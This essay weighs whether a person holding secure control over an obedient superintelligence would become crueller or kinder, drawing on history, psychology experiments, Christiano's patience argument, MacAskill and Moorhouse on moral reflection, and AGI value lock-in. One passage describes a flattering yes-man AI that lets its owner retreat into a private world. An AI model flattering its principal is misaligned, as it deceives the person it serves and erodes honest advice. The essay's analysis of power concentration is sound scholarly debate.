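People who would otherwise have lived quietly may kill when they have to compete for power. For much of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, a new Ottoman sultan had his brothers killed so that they could not challenge him. When Mehmed III came to the throne in 1595, he had 19 brothers strangled. Even a gentle prince could not safely refuse to compete, because a brother who took the throne would have him killed. The routine killings stopped in the seventeenth century because the dynasty changed the rules of succession, not because princes became kinder. It began to confine spare princes and usually gave the throne to the eldest male.

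Even without such rules, a small number of dangerous people can take a disproportionate share of powerful positions. Suppose that 1 percent of people are malevolent and that they are each ten times as likely as other people to gain control. In a group of 100, the malevolent person would have 10 chances and the other 99 people would have one each. That is 10 chances out of 109, so about 9 percent of controllers would be malevolent.

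An advantage of this size could build up gradually. If a career has five stages, and malevolent people are 1.6 times as likely as others to get through each one, they will be about ten times as likely to reach the top. The bias would be hard to notice in any single promotion. The share of malevolent people at the top also depends on how common they are to begin with, as the table shows.

| Share of people who are malevolent | 5 times as likely to gain control | 10 times as likely | 50 times as likely |
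|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent of controllers | 9 percent | 34 percent |
| 10 percent | 36 percent of controllers | 53 percent | 85 percent |

Much of the disagreement about these numbers comes from different definitions of "malevolent". In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann use the word for people who score high on traits such as psychopathy, sadism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). They think that Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had such traits, and that people like them could use advanced technology to do far more harm.

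One of Herd's critics in an online discussion guessed that 8 to 10 percent of people are narcissists, sadists or psychopaths, and that such people are about five times as common among those who will control AGI. On those figures, roughly a third of controllers would have at least one of these traits. Herd's figure of under 1 percent covers only people with more sadism than empathy. The critic's definition probably includes some people who would rule tolerably, since a narcissist might treat his subjects well to enjoy their gratitude. But Herd's definition leaves out people who feel very little for anyone and would let millions suffer rather than change their plans.

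Nobody has measured how much more likely malevolent people are to gain supreme power. The best evidence on ordinary leadership is from *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay et al., 2019), which combined 92 samples. It found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely than others to become leaders and slightly less effective once they did. This is some evidence against malevolent people having a large advantage in gaining power. But violence and fraud sometimes help people win control of a country, while most workplaces punish them, so findings about office managers may not apply well to dictators.

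Whether dishonest people seek power more than others do seems to depend on what the position offers them. In an experiment in India, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) paid students according to the numbers they reported after rolling a die in private. Students whose totals were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. When Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) did similar research in Denmark, the more honest students were the ones who wanted to work for the government. A likely explanation is that officials can make much more money from corruption in India than in Denmark.

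Control over a superintelligence would offer almost everything, so it would attract people who want to cure diseases, people who want to dominate others, and perhaps people who want neither but are afraid of who else might gain control first. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests of malevolence that are hard to fake to screen candidates for powerful positions. Even an imperfect test could help if malevolent candidates agreed to take it. Suppose that 9 percent of candidates are malevolent, and that a test catches 80 percent of them while wrongly rejecting 10 percent of the others. About 2 percent of those who passed would be malevolent.

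### The case that secure power improves people

Herd accepts much of this. He thinks the contest for power attracts worse people than average and makes them worse still. He parts company with Acton over what happens once the contest is over. Herd's argument goes like this:

1. People's conduct, and eventually their character, depends heavily on their circumstances.
2. Danger, rivalry and dishonest advisers made past rulers worse.
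3. A controller with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would face no danger and could have honest advice whenever he wanted it.
4. His conduct would therefore improve, and his character would follow over decades or centuries.

The second premise has good historical support. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800 and found that about 15 percent were murdered. Few soldiers have had such a dangerous job. If Acton based his conclusion on kings and popes, he based it on frightened men, none of whom had absolute power in Herd's sense.

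Augustus, the first Roman emperor, is perhaps the best example in Herd's favor. As a young man fighting for power, he helped draw up lists of hundreds of political opponents to be executed. After defeating his last serious rival, he ruled for more than forty years with considerable restraint. The philosopher Seneca refused to call this mercy because he thought Augustus had merely grown tired of cruelty, though the difference would hardly have mattered to the emperor's subjects.

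Stalin is harder to fit into this account. He had beaten every serious rival by the early 1930s, yet in 1937 and 1938 his police shot nearly 700,000 people. Herd could answer, correctly, that Stalin still feared plots and foreign invasion. But if we assume that every cruel ruler felt insecure, no historical case could count against the thesis. It would be more useful to know whether being safe makes a suspicious man feel safe. Even if a superintelligence truthfully told him that nobody was plotting against him, he might start to suspect the superintelligence.

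Herd also observes that happy people almost never abuse those in their power, and expects a controller to be happy because he could ask his AI how to become so. This seems roughly right about how happy people treat their children and dogs, but much less convincing about other animals, since millions of happy people eat eggs from caged hens every day. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people can have great empathy for those inside their moral circle and be cruel to those outside it. If so, making the controller happier would do little for beings outside his.

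Herd's claim that secure power "purifies" people is more modest than it sounds. He means that it gives them time to make their beliefs and values more coherent. He admits that this would be very bad if a person's values were bad on balance. A sadist with a thousand years to think might become a more consistent sadist. This is why Herd still puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 percent for the people most likely to gain control.

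That range leaves little room for power to corrupt people, as Acton said it tends to. If 9 percent of controllers were malevolent from the start, and power corrupted just one in twenty of the others, nearly 14 percent would turn out badly. Herd's estimate therefore holds only if few malevolent people reach the top and power corrupts hardly anybody who gets there. He thinks both are likely, but the experiments with money give some reason to doubt that power corrupts so few.

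### What safety would leave unchanged

Several readers of the debate doubted that physical safety would change a ruler as much as Herd expects. One pointed out that many people are already safe and healthy but still worry about what others think of them. A dictator safe from assassins could still fear contempt, and might try to control a whole culture to protect his reputation.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Chief Learning Officer's *Power Corrupts, Especially When It Lacks Status, New Study Shows* describes research by Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky, who randomly assigned students high or low power and high or low status in a business exercise. Students with power but little status were the most likely to make their partners do humiliating things. The researchers' explanation is that low status feels unpleasant and threatening, and power frees people to act on those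 feelings. A controller who suspected that his subjects secretly despised him might be in the same position, even if his hold on power were secure.

Herd grants that the worry about status is a good one, but replies that fear of embarrassment is much milder than fear that one's family will be tortured, and that the easiest way to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want. He also says that a ruler could have the AI make everyone admire him and that this need not do much harm in itself, though he doubts it would satisfy anyone who wanted real admiration. This is an odd concession, because elsewhere he treats control over people's thoughts as obviously evil and relies on most rulers to see it that way.

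Another commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often rethink their lives after something goes wrong, such as an illness, a divorce or a humiliating argument. Otherwise they tend to look for entertainment, and a superintelligence could provide more than anyone could get through. The commenter asked readers to imagine that the person controlling it is a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and meets no difficulty unless he requests it. Children mature partly by being told "no", so he probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult.

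An adult controller would at least have been corrected by parents and playmates as a child. But people can lose good habits when nobody insists on them, and few adults would ask for that kind of correction. Herd falls back on the argument that generosity would demand little of a ruler, so even one who never improved could still tell his AI to make everyone's life better. That may be enough for a good outcome, but Herd thereby gives up the claim that power would make him a better person.

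The same commenter thinks Herd assumes that the controller will sooner or later ask for help in becoming wiser. A very long reign gives a ruler more chances to improve, but also more chances to do something foolish that he can't undo. Suppose he has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of asking for this help. Over a century, the chance that he asks at least once is about 97 percent. But suppose he is also ten times as likely on any given day to ask for some other permanent change to himself, such as having the AI remove his capacity for doubt. Whichever request comes first decides the matter, and the wise one would come first only one time in eleven.

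Cousin_it's main objection is that a ruler would not want an honest adviser. Rulers have always preferred yes-men, he says, and now they want an AI that says yes. A flattering AI could help its owner withdraw into a world of his own, where other people seemed less and less real. Herd thinks a superintelligence would hardly flatter by accident, so flattery would have to be a deliberate choice. He also thinks a person who had ordered his AI to soften the truth would remember doing it. But he admits that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this habit would tempt a ruler to give that order.

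Hot Air's *Does power really corrupt?* (2016) describes rigged laboratory games of Monopoly in which one player collected a double salary and rolled two dice while the opponent rolled one. The winners ignored this advantage and said they had won on merit. Someone who controlled advanced AI because of luck and a few months' head start could likewise come to believe he deserved his position, and he would then have less reason to ask his AI whether he did.

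### Evidence about a position nobody has held

No experiment can reproduce secure control of the world for a century. The games with money show how people act when they have a little more freedom to be selfish, but a leader with three followers has neither of the conditions that Herd considers decisive, which are lifelong safety and enough wealth to have everything he wants. The games do count against any simple belief that ordinary decency survives temptation, but they can't show whether somebody who had already taken everything he wanted would keep taking more.

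Historical rulers had power over real lives for decades, so they are a better guide to long-term changes in character. But they also lived with danger, scarcity and flattery, and it is very hard to tell how much of their cruelty each of these caused. Herd is right that the record doesn't refute him, but it gives him little support, because it contains no rulers who were perfectly safe and perfectly informed, which are the cases he needs.

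Our power over animals comes closer to what he describes, since humans have had nothing to fear from dogs or chickens for thousands of years. Most owners treat their dogs affectionately, which suggests that secure power and fondness go well together. Chickens have benefited much less from our security, partly because treating them better costs money. The comparison gives some hope for beings the controller already likes, but very little for others.

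The old evidence applies fully to the period before anyone is secure. Whoever gains control of advanced technology will probably have competed for it under familiar conditions, with rivals to fear, allies to reward and good reasons to act before somebody else does. If security does improve people, it will do so only after competition has determined who rules and shaped his habits, and he may make some of his most important decisions in his first few weeks in power.

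## Whether values would improve with time and reflection

A controller who does nothing irreversible in his first weeks may have centuries ahead of him. Many people expect values to improve over that time, either because people with better values slowly gain influence or because people who think for longer change their minds. Someone could accept either idea without the other. For example, a society might become kinder because kind people came to own more of it, even if nobody's values changed.

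### The argument that patience wins

A common fear is that competition rewards the ruthless until nobody kind has any influence left. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2013 blog post that this fear is mostly mistaken. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who wants something from the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and protect them now, whatever that something is.
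2. A person who wants to fill the universe with happy people will therefore compete as hard as a person who wants to fill it with copies of himself.
3. People who care about the distant future save more, plan further ahead and take more trouble over their successors than people who don't, so their values gain influence.
4. What people want for the distant future is mostly altruistic, or at least decent.
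5. Decent values will therefore shape most of the future.

The argument fits the future better than the past, because people have never been able to pass on their values reliably. Children grow up with ideas of their own. A foundation has to hire its staff from the general population, so its aims drift back towards everyone else's. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be lent to young tradesmen and not fully spent for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds held about $6.5 million between them, but the apprentices he wanted to help had largely disappeared, and the trustees had found other uses for much of the money. Christiano expects patience to matter more once people can build machines or organisations that keep their makers' goals.

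An example with invented figures shows how quickly saving could shift influence. Suppose all wealth earns 5 percent a year and patient people own 1 percent of it. They spend 1 percent of their wealth each year, while everyone else spends 4 percent of theirs. The patient people's wealth then grows by 4 percent a year and everyone else's by 1 percent. The patient people own half of all wealth after about 157 years and 90 percent after about 232 years.

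Christiano's claim that these people would have decent values is less secure. He expects that without their short-term wishes, people would be left with something close to the moral views they already profess. He guesses that if they bargained successfully, the result might be a tenth as good as a world run on his own values, but probably not as little as a thousandth as good. He also thinks altruists would create most of the future's value even with only 1 percent of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create happy new beings. He acknowledges that his impressions come mainly from academics and intellectuals.

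If he is right, pigs should benefit, because people profess much more concern for farmed animals than they show when they shop. The benefit is less clear for beings that people seldom think about, such as fish and digital minds.

### People who are patient and wrong

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) disputes each premise of Christiano's argument. Its best-developed objection is that fanatics, including Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists, have also cared intensely about the distant future and been willing to make great sacrifices for it. If patience brings influence, these groups would gain it too.

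He illustrates the problem with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how one type spreads through a population:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across everyone. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average and shrinks when it spreads more slowly. If the population contains only patient altruists and short-term thinkers, and the altruists always spread faster by some fixed amount, they eventually make up nearly the whole population. Crawford calculates that altruists who start at 1 percent and spread 50 percent faster than everyone else would make up 60 percent of the population within ten years. He also says that with a 10 percent advantage they would reach 5 percent in 7 years, but his equation gives about 17.

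He then adds fanatics, who start at only 0.2 percent but spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the altruists and 1 for everyone else. His settings give these shares:

| Time | Patient altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 0.2 percent | 98.8 percent |
| 5 | 10 percent | 9 percent | 81 percent |
| 8 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 36 percent |
| 10 | 18 percent | 71 percent | 12 percent |
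| 15 | 5 percent | 94 percent | under 1 percent |

The altruists would see their numbers grow for the first five steps and might well conclude that Christiano was right, even though they would already be losing to a group that began at a fifth of their size.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than altruists forever. In another version of his model, fanatical groups take turns spreading very fast and shrink the rest of the time, and the altruists win by growing steadily. Nazism is some evidence for this version, since it won millions of followers within a few years and then collapsed in a war it had started. Crawford replies that fanatics recruit best in times of fear and upheaval, and that they need few followers if they are willing to seize power by force.

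A group can also be patient without being either fanatical or altruistic towards everyone. The Amish have grown from a few thousand people in 1900 to about 400,000 today because they have large families and most of their children stay in the church. They threaten nobody, but they don't aim at the welfare of all sentient beings. As Forethought points out, a person could also be entirely selfish and patient because they expect to be alive in a thousand years.

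Christiano's claim that far-sighted people gain influence has its own problems. Crawford argues that people who think carefully about the distant future are reluctant to do anything drastic, because they know how much is at stake, how little anyone can predict and how likely their own values are to be mistaken. People with short-term aims don't share this reluctance, and they can change the distant future without meaning to. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

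Christiano can accept that impatient people affect the future, as the example shows. His point was that their effects don't add up to anything, because nobody is steering them. The hesitation of careful people damages his argument more, because selection takes time. In the savings example, the patient minority still owned less than 3 percent of everything after 30 years. If somebody bold settles within those 30 years how the world uses advanced technology, the minority's later growth will never happen.

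Even a world run by patient altruists could go wrong. They might fail to build AI that shares their values, or succeed and later find that they no longer hold those values. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way of putting a probability on a good future. That seems too strong if it means we have learned nothing. His objections show that competition among people who plan ahead gives no special advantage to kind people, but they don't refute Christiano's point, in reply to the original fear, that such competition gives no special advantage to selfish people either.

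### A test for moral reflection

Even if selection doesn't reliably put better people in charge, those in charge might develop better values through reflection. In their 2025 Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. This could fail to happen if only a few people reached the correct view, if most people agreed on a wrong one, or if they reached the correct view but ignored it.

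A society that passed this test would have little to fear from concentrated power, because even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and then do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

People already agree about a great deal, which is one reason to believe that values would improve with time and reflection, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some of this agreement comes from pressure rather than thought. The Mormon church defended polygamy until the American government put it under heavy pressure to stop. In 1890 its president said he had received a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A ruler whom nobody could pressure would not have this reason to agree with other people.

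Another reason to expect values to improve is the moral progress of the past few centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that we judge the past by modern values, so naturally history seems to lead towards them. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could have gone differently if, for example, the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Or they may have spread because industrial societies that hold them tend to prosper, in which case the spread could stop once human labour has no economic value. The progress may still have been real, since abolitionists, for example, gave reasons that still look good. But if it depended on particular conditions, it may not continue without them.

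### Reflection as a long walk

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they each walk 100 miles, they may end up very far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so today's broad agreement is little evidence that people would still agree after a million years of thought.

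Suppose two walkers start together and each takes one-metre steps in random directions. They will typically be about 10 metres apart after 50 steps and about 1.4 kilometres apart after a million. If both also move 1 percent of the way back towards the same tree before each step, they will typically stay about 10 metres apart however long they walk. So even a weak pull is enough to keep people's values close together if it is always towards the same point. Without such a pull, more reflection takes them further apart.

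Much of the disagreement about reflection is about whether anything would make people's values converge. Learning the facts could bring some agreement. People who disagree about euthanasia, for example, may only disagree about what would happen if it were legal, and a superintelligence could settle that. It could also point out plain mistakes in reasoning. But it is uncertain whether anything would bring people closer to agreement once they agreed on all the facts and had corrected all their mistakes.

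Advanced technology might also make values change more. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some people will remain much as they are while others enhance their bodies or become digital minds and rewrite their own characters, with advisers trained in different ways. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader argued that such changes would make future people so unlike us that we should expect the future to be neither good nor bad on average. Moorhouse replied that the series had left out bad futures to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill did not consider them very unlikely.

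Almost any being that can suffer will try to avoid its own suffering, so beings who control their own lives have some tendency towards good lives, however strange their other values are. This tendency doesn't protect beings who lack that control.

### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are correct, people's views could converge on the moral truth as they reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that realism makes agreement more likely, but they doubt that people would act on what they agreed about. The moral truth might have nothing to do with what people want, so it could well strike most of them as bizarre.

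The effect of reflection depends on how moral beliefs motivate people. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong must be at least a little less inclined to steal. If so, people have a motive to avoid learning moral truths that would make them give up things they enjoy, much as many of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think that someone can believe stealing is wrong and not care. If so, people might discover the moral truth and carry on as before, as many of us do when we accept that we should give more to charity.

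People can't avoid an unwelcome conclusion without some idea of where an argument leads, so the worry that they will avoid such conclusions is weaker than it looks. A ruler who began thinking about ethics out of curiosity might be convinced before he realized he wouldn't like the conclusion. But he could still avoid the whole subject, and with so much else to enjoy, he might not notice he was doing it.

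If there are no objective moral truths, then on one popular view, what is right for a person to promote is whatever they would want after reflecting in the way they would most like to. Doing what is right is then less demanding, since it starts from the person's own wishes. But there is no longer a single correct answer for everyone to converge on, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect different people to reach the same views. Each person has to decide how far to trust first impressions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their present views.

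They argue that two people who became utilitarians would still disagree. The two would have to settle what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what size and kind of brain produces the most pleasure from a given amount of energy. If there were ten such questions, and the two had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing on each, their chance of agreeing on all ten would be about 11 percent.

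This argument assumes that people need to agree on nearly everything, because MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking about a future that achieves most of the value it possibly could. They believe only a very narrow range of futures would do so. After weighing these arguments and the chance that people with different values would strike bargains, MacAskill puts the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at 5 to 10 percent of the best possible. A merely good world requires much less agreement. Two utilitarians who disagreed about the ideal size of a brain would both still close the pig farms. The case against convergence is therefore strong for reaching the best possible future, but much weaker for ending the worst cruelties.

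### Refusing advice from a wiser self

A superintelligence might be able to tell people what they would think after a million years of careful reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a person could eventually run billions of simulations of this reflection, each starting from different assumptions. They doubt that many people would follow the advice of their simulated selves.

They give the example of someone buying his partner a birthday present. He may suspect that after countless years of reflection he could no longer justify spending the money on her rather than on a stranger who needed it more. He will probably buy the present anyway, and most of us would think no worse of him. We might even think his wiser self had lost something.

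The wiser self could explain its reasons, but the explanation might not help. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. They suspect most people today would reject the idea of such reflection as senseless, assume it wouldn't change their views, or find the person it produced unpleasantly alien.

People are far more willing to change gradually than all at once. A 15-year-old shown a film of herself at 50 might be horrified by her opinions and her choice of husband, but few 50-year-olds want to return to the values they had at 15. A ruler with centuries to reflect could gradually come to hold a view he would have rejected at first. Reflection is therefore more likely to change people than the thought experiment suggests. That doesn't make the change more likely to be good, because people can accept small steps towards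 cruelty just as easily.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that lack this reluctance and change their values in response to moral argument.

### Whether a secure ruler would become a kind of utilitarian

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd expects reflection to lead most people to a tolerant concern that he calls "roughly libertarian utilitarianism". A ruler with such values would presumably close the pig farms and let people live as they liked, while keeping some galaxies for his own enjoyment.

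Herd bases the prediction on human nature and says he is not claiming that there are moral truths. He thinks most people already have some goodwill, and that a more coherent version of it would extend to everyone. He also thinks most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this kind of position the least plausible of the main possibilities. If arguments or experiences can draw minds towards the same values, they see no reason why this should happen only to humans, so aliens and AIs might converge with us too. If nothing can, they think humans won't converge with one another either, because shared human instincts are too vague to produce agreement. But they are again requiring agreement on very exact values. Herd's libertarian utilitarianism is vague enough that shared instincts might be sufficient,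 and he would count many versions of it as good.

Readers of the debate also objected that Herd assumes other people think as he does. He finds it hard to believe that a ruler would choose a dull universe full of suburbs and never change his mind. One commenter replied that a Christian might find it just as hard to believe that a ruler would never turn to God. The commenter also doubted that most people care much about having coherent values, compared with other things. An AI adviser could also truthfully tell a ruler that studying Confucianism or Christianity would make him happier, and the ruler might then reflect for a thousand years within that tradition.

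The objection is good, because people who enjoy arguing about ethics online want consistency much more than the population rulers come from does. Consistency also doesn't determine which way a person will change. A man who loves his dog and eats pork can become more consistent by giving up pork or by deciding that pigs don't matter.

Some evidence suggests that people find the second way easier. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status and mind to meat animals* (2010), Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave volunteers either dried beef or dried nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and rated a cow's moral status lower. The effect of one snack may not last, but most people eat meat every day and so may keep renewing it.

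### What philosophers think about meat and what they eat

Professional philosophers are the nearest thing we have to people who have reflected for a long time. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions about philosophy. About 45 percent said it is wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. The figure was 54 percent among specialists in normative ethics, who study general theories of right and wrong, and 57 percent among specialists in applied ethics.

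One estimate for the general public is 13 percent, though the figure depends heavily on the question asked. In the Sentience Institute's 2017 poll, 33 percent of Americans said they would support a ban on all animal farming, about six times the share who call themselves vegetarian. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust made a fairer comparison by asking professors in different fields the same question, as described in *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2016). Sixty percent of ethicists, 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors outside philosophy said that eating meat was morally bad.

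These figures could mean that careful thought reveals that eating meat is wrong. They could also mean that people who already worry about animals are more likely to study ethics, or that philosophers pick up the opinion from one another. Specialists would object to meat more often than other people under all three explanations, so we can't tell from the surveys which is right.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer avoided self-selection by assigning 1,143 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of the meat group's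 larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while the charity group's share stayed at 52 percent.

So a small amount of teaching can change both opinions and behavior, at least for a while. The researchers couldn't tell what caused the change. A video of animals suffering may move viewers without giving them any new reason to change their minds, and students may adopt what they think their teacher believes.

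Culture seems to have a large effect on what people conclude about ethics, even after long reflection. Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant thought about ethics for most of their lives and saw little or nothing wrong with eating animals. Modern philosophers have read Singer's *Animal Liberation*, often as students, and many of them live in cities where going without meat is easy. But Plutarch and Porphyry argued against eating meat in antiquity, and Jains in India reached the same conclusion from very different beliefs. When people who have never heard of one another reach the same view, that is some evidence that culture isn't the only cause.

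Much disagreement remains among the philosophers surveyed. Over 40 percent of specialists in applied ethics did not say that eating meat is wrong, even though they knew the arguments well. The philosophers were also divided about ethical theory, with roughly a third favouring each of the main approaches, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties or by the character they express. If long reflection led most people to a form of utilitarianism, we might expect it to be more common among philosophers, who reflect for a living. Herd could reply that forty years of reflection with a human brain is far less than centuries of reflection with a superintelligence's help.

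Ethicists' conduct gives less reason to hope that better beliefs will produce better behaviour. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's research, 60 percent of ethicists thought eating the meat of mammals was bad, but 37 percent said they had eaten some at their last evening meal. The figure for professors outside philosophy was 45 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ethicists were also no more likely than their colleagues to vote, answer students' emails or keep in touch with their mothers. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that specialised ethics books were more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

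Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same pattern, except that ethicists disapproved of meat more than other professors did and said they ate less of it. Moral reflection may have more effect on what people eat than on whether they return library books, though the professors reported their own habits.

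An ethicist who gives up meat has to cook different meals and disappoint her relatives at Christmas. Someone with an obedient superintelligence could have a perfect meat substitute within hours. He should therefore be more likely than an ethicist to act on the belief that eating meat is wrong, if he comes to hold it.

### The mildly kind controller over several centuries

Selection for patience would have very little effect on the values of a controller who owned everything and did not die. Nobody could outsave or outvote him, so he would stay in control whether he was patient or not. Christiano's argument applies only where many people have secure property and plenty of time to compete. It would start to apply again if the controller let others build up their own wealth, or if he had to choose an heir. In the second case, the people who cared most about the world after his death would work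 hardest to win his favour, and some of them would be fanatics.

He would have to rely on reflection instead, and it would probably help some beings much more than others. Suppose he asks his AI what he would believe after a million years of thought. It tells him that he would be horrified by pig farms, worry about insects, and give most of the galaxies he has set aside for himself to small digital minds that enjoy every moment of their lives. He already dislikes cruelty to pigs, and ending it requires no sacrifice from him, so he closes the farms at once. He finds the concern for insects peculiar and says he will think about it. He rejects the part about the galaxies because he does not want to become someone who would give them away.

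His response would end one of the largest sources of suffering in the world. It would also leave out every being whose claims he found too strange or too expensive to meet. The AI could not call his choice inconsistent, because he never promised to follow its advice. A different ruler might accept the advice about insects but refuse to give up pork because his grandfather raised pigs.

All of this requires him to ask the question while he can still act on the answer. In the savings example, patient savers took 157 years to gain half the world's wealth, but he could give an irreversible order on his first afternoon.

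## How early values could become permanent, and what sharing power would change

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Someone who owns aircraft or a radio station can bomb or persuade people who don't. Lewis thought contraception extends this power to future generations, because it lets people alive now decide whether later people will exist and, through selective breeding, what they will be like.

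Every generation shapes the next, but children have always been able to reject part of what their parents taught them. Lewis imagined a generation that learned how to give its descendants whatever characters it liked. People born afterwards might own far better machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors because somebody else would already have decided how they would want to use those machines. He expected a few hundred planners to make this decision for billions of people.

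He also doubted that the planners would be kind. He thought that because they would be choosing everyone else's conscience, they could no longer treat their own as an authority and would have only their whims to guide them. This part of the argument is weaker, since the planners might pass on the morality they grew up with. But that would preserve its mistakes too. Permanently fixing the common morality of 1943, for example, would have preserved its attitudes to race, homosexuality and the treatment of hens.

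Breeders have already done to chickens much of what Lewis feared for people. A 2014 University of Alberta study compared a breed unchanged since 1957 with one from 2005, raised on the same feed. At eight weeks, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. Many chickens of such breeds have trouble walking. Breeders wanted more meat and didn't intend to make the birds lame, but chicks can't reject any of the traits bred into them.

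### What used to end regimes

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky explains why none managed it. Rulers died, and a lot changed when power passed to someone else. Younger people with different values replaced older ones. No government could see or control everything its subjects did. Droughts or shortages upset its plans, and foreign enemies attacked. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove nearly all of these causes of change, though perhaps not foreign enemies.

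*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed account of how early values could become permanent. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a complicated set of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for millions or even trillions of years.

A ruler's death would no longer interrupt his plans if he could upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had done this in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. In reality, Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners.

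The values themselves would not have to fade either. Suppose that each copy of a constitution has a 1 percent chance of damage in any year, and that once a year a machine compares all the copies and restores them to the majority version. With three copies, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With 11 copies, it is about 1 in 2 billion. With 21 copies, the chance of losing the text at any point in a billion years is about 1 in 30 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so a careful ruler would keep them far apart and hard to hack.

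Even a perfect text of the constitution would leave room for argument about its meaning. Forethought's essay proposes storing the AI that first learned to interpret it, so that later systems could check their readings against that AI's. The essay compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

A ruler could enforce a constitution without anyone's consent. Hume argued that even an emperor had to persuade his guards, but a ruler could build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that didn't. Forethought expects most new beings to be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, so the ruler's subjects might never want to rebel, in which case he would not need to spy on them.

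The American founders gave this sort of protection to a great wrong, the slave trade, but only for 20 years. Their constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and ruled out any amendment that would have changed this. Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day it could. If the founders had left out the date and had the clause enforced by a machine that nobody could outvote or switch off, the trade might still be legal.

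Values could become locked in without a tyrant imposing them. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific ideas tend to gain acceptance when their opponents die and a younger generation grows up. Forethought suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, ordinary parents and companies that designed new minds to share their own values could halt moral progress without meaning to.

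### How a short reign could become permanent

A ruler wouldn't need all this technology when he first takes power. If he can be nearly sure of staying in power for 10 years, he can use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

As Karnofsky points out, an open society also risks becoming closed every year, and once closed it may never reopen. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5 percent chance that someone takes over an open society and makes their rule permanent. The chance of this happening is then 39 percent within a century and 92 percent within five centuries.

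Well-meaning people could also be tempted to entrench their values. A liberal might reason that if she doesn't, a fascist could entrench his instead, and the fascist could reason the same way about her. MacAskill thinks the stakes are high. In his personal judgement, uncertainty about the value of the future, measured by its variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

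Competition between societies is the main reason to doubt that anything would last so long. However well a government controls its own territory, others can attack it. Karnofsky takes this seriously but describes several ways competition could end. Whoever developed the technology first might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The great powers might divide the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Even continued competition could lead to a predictable outcome that nobody chose, in which the beings that worked hardest and fought best filled the galaxy.

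### Whether a ruler would bind himself

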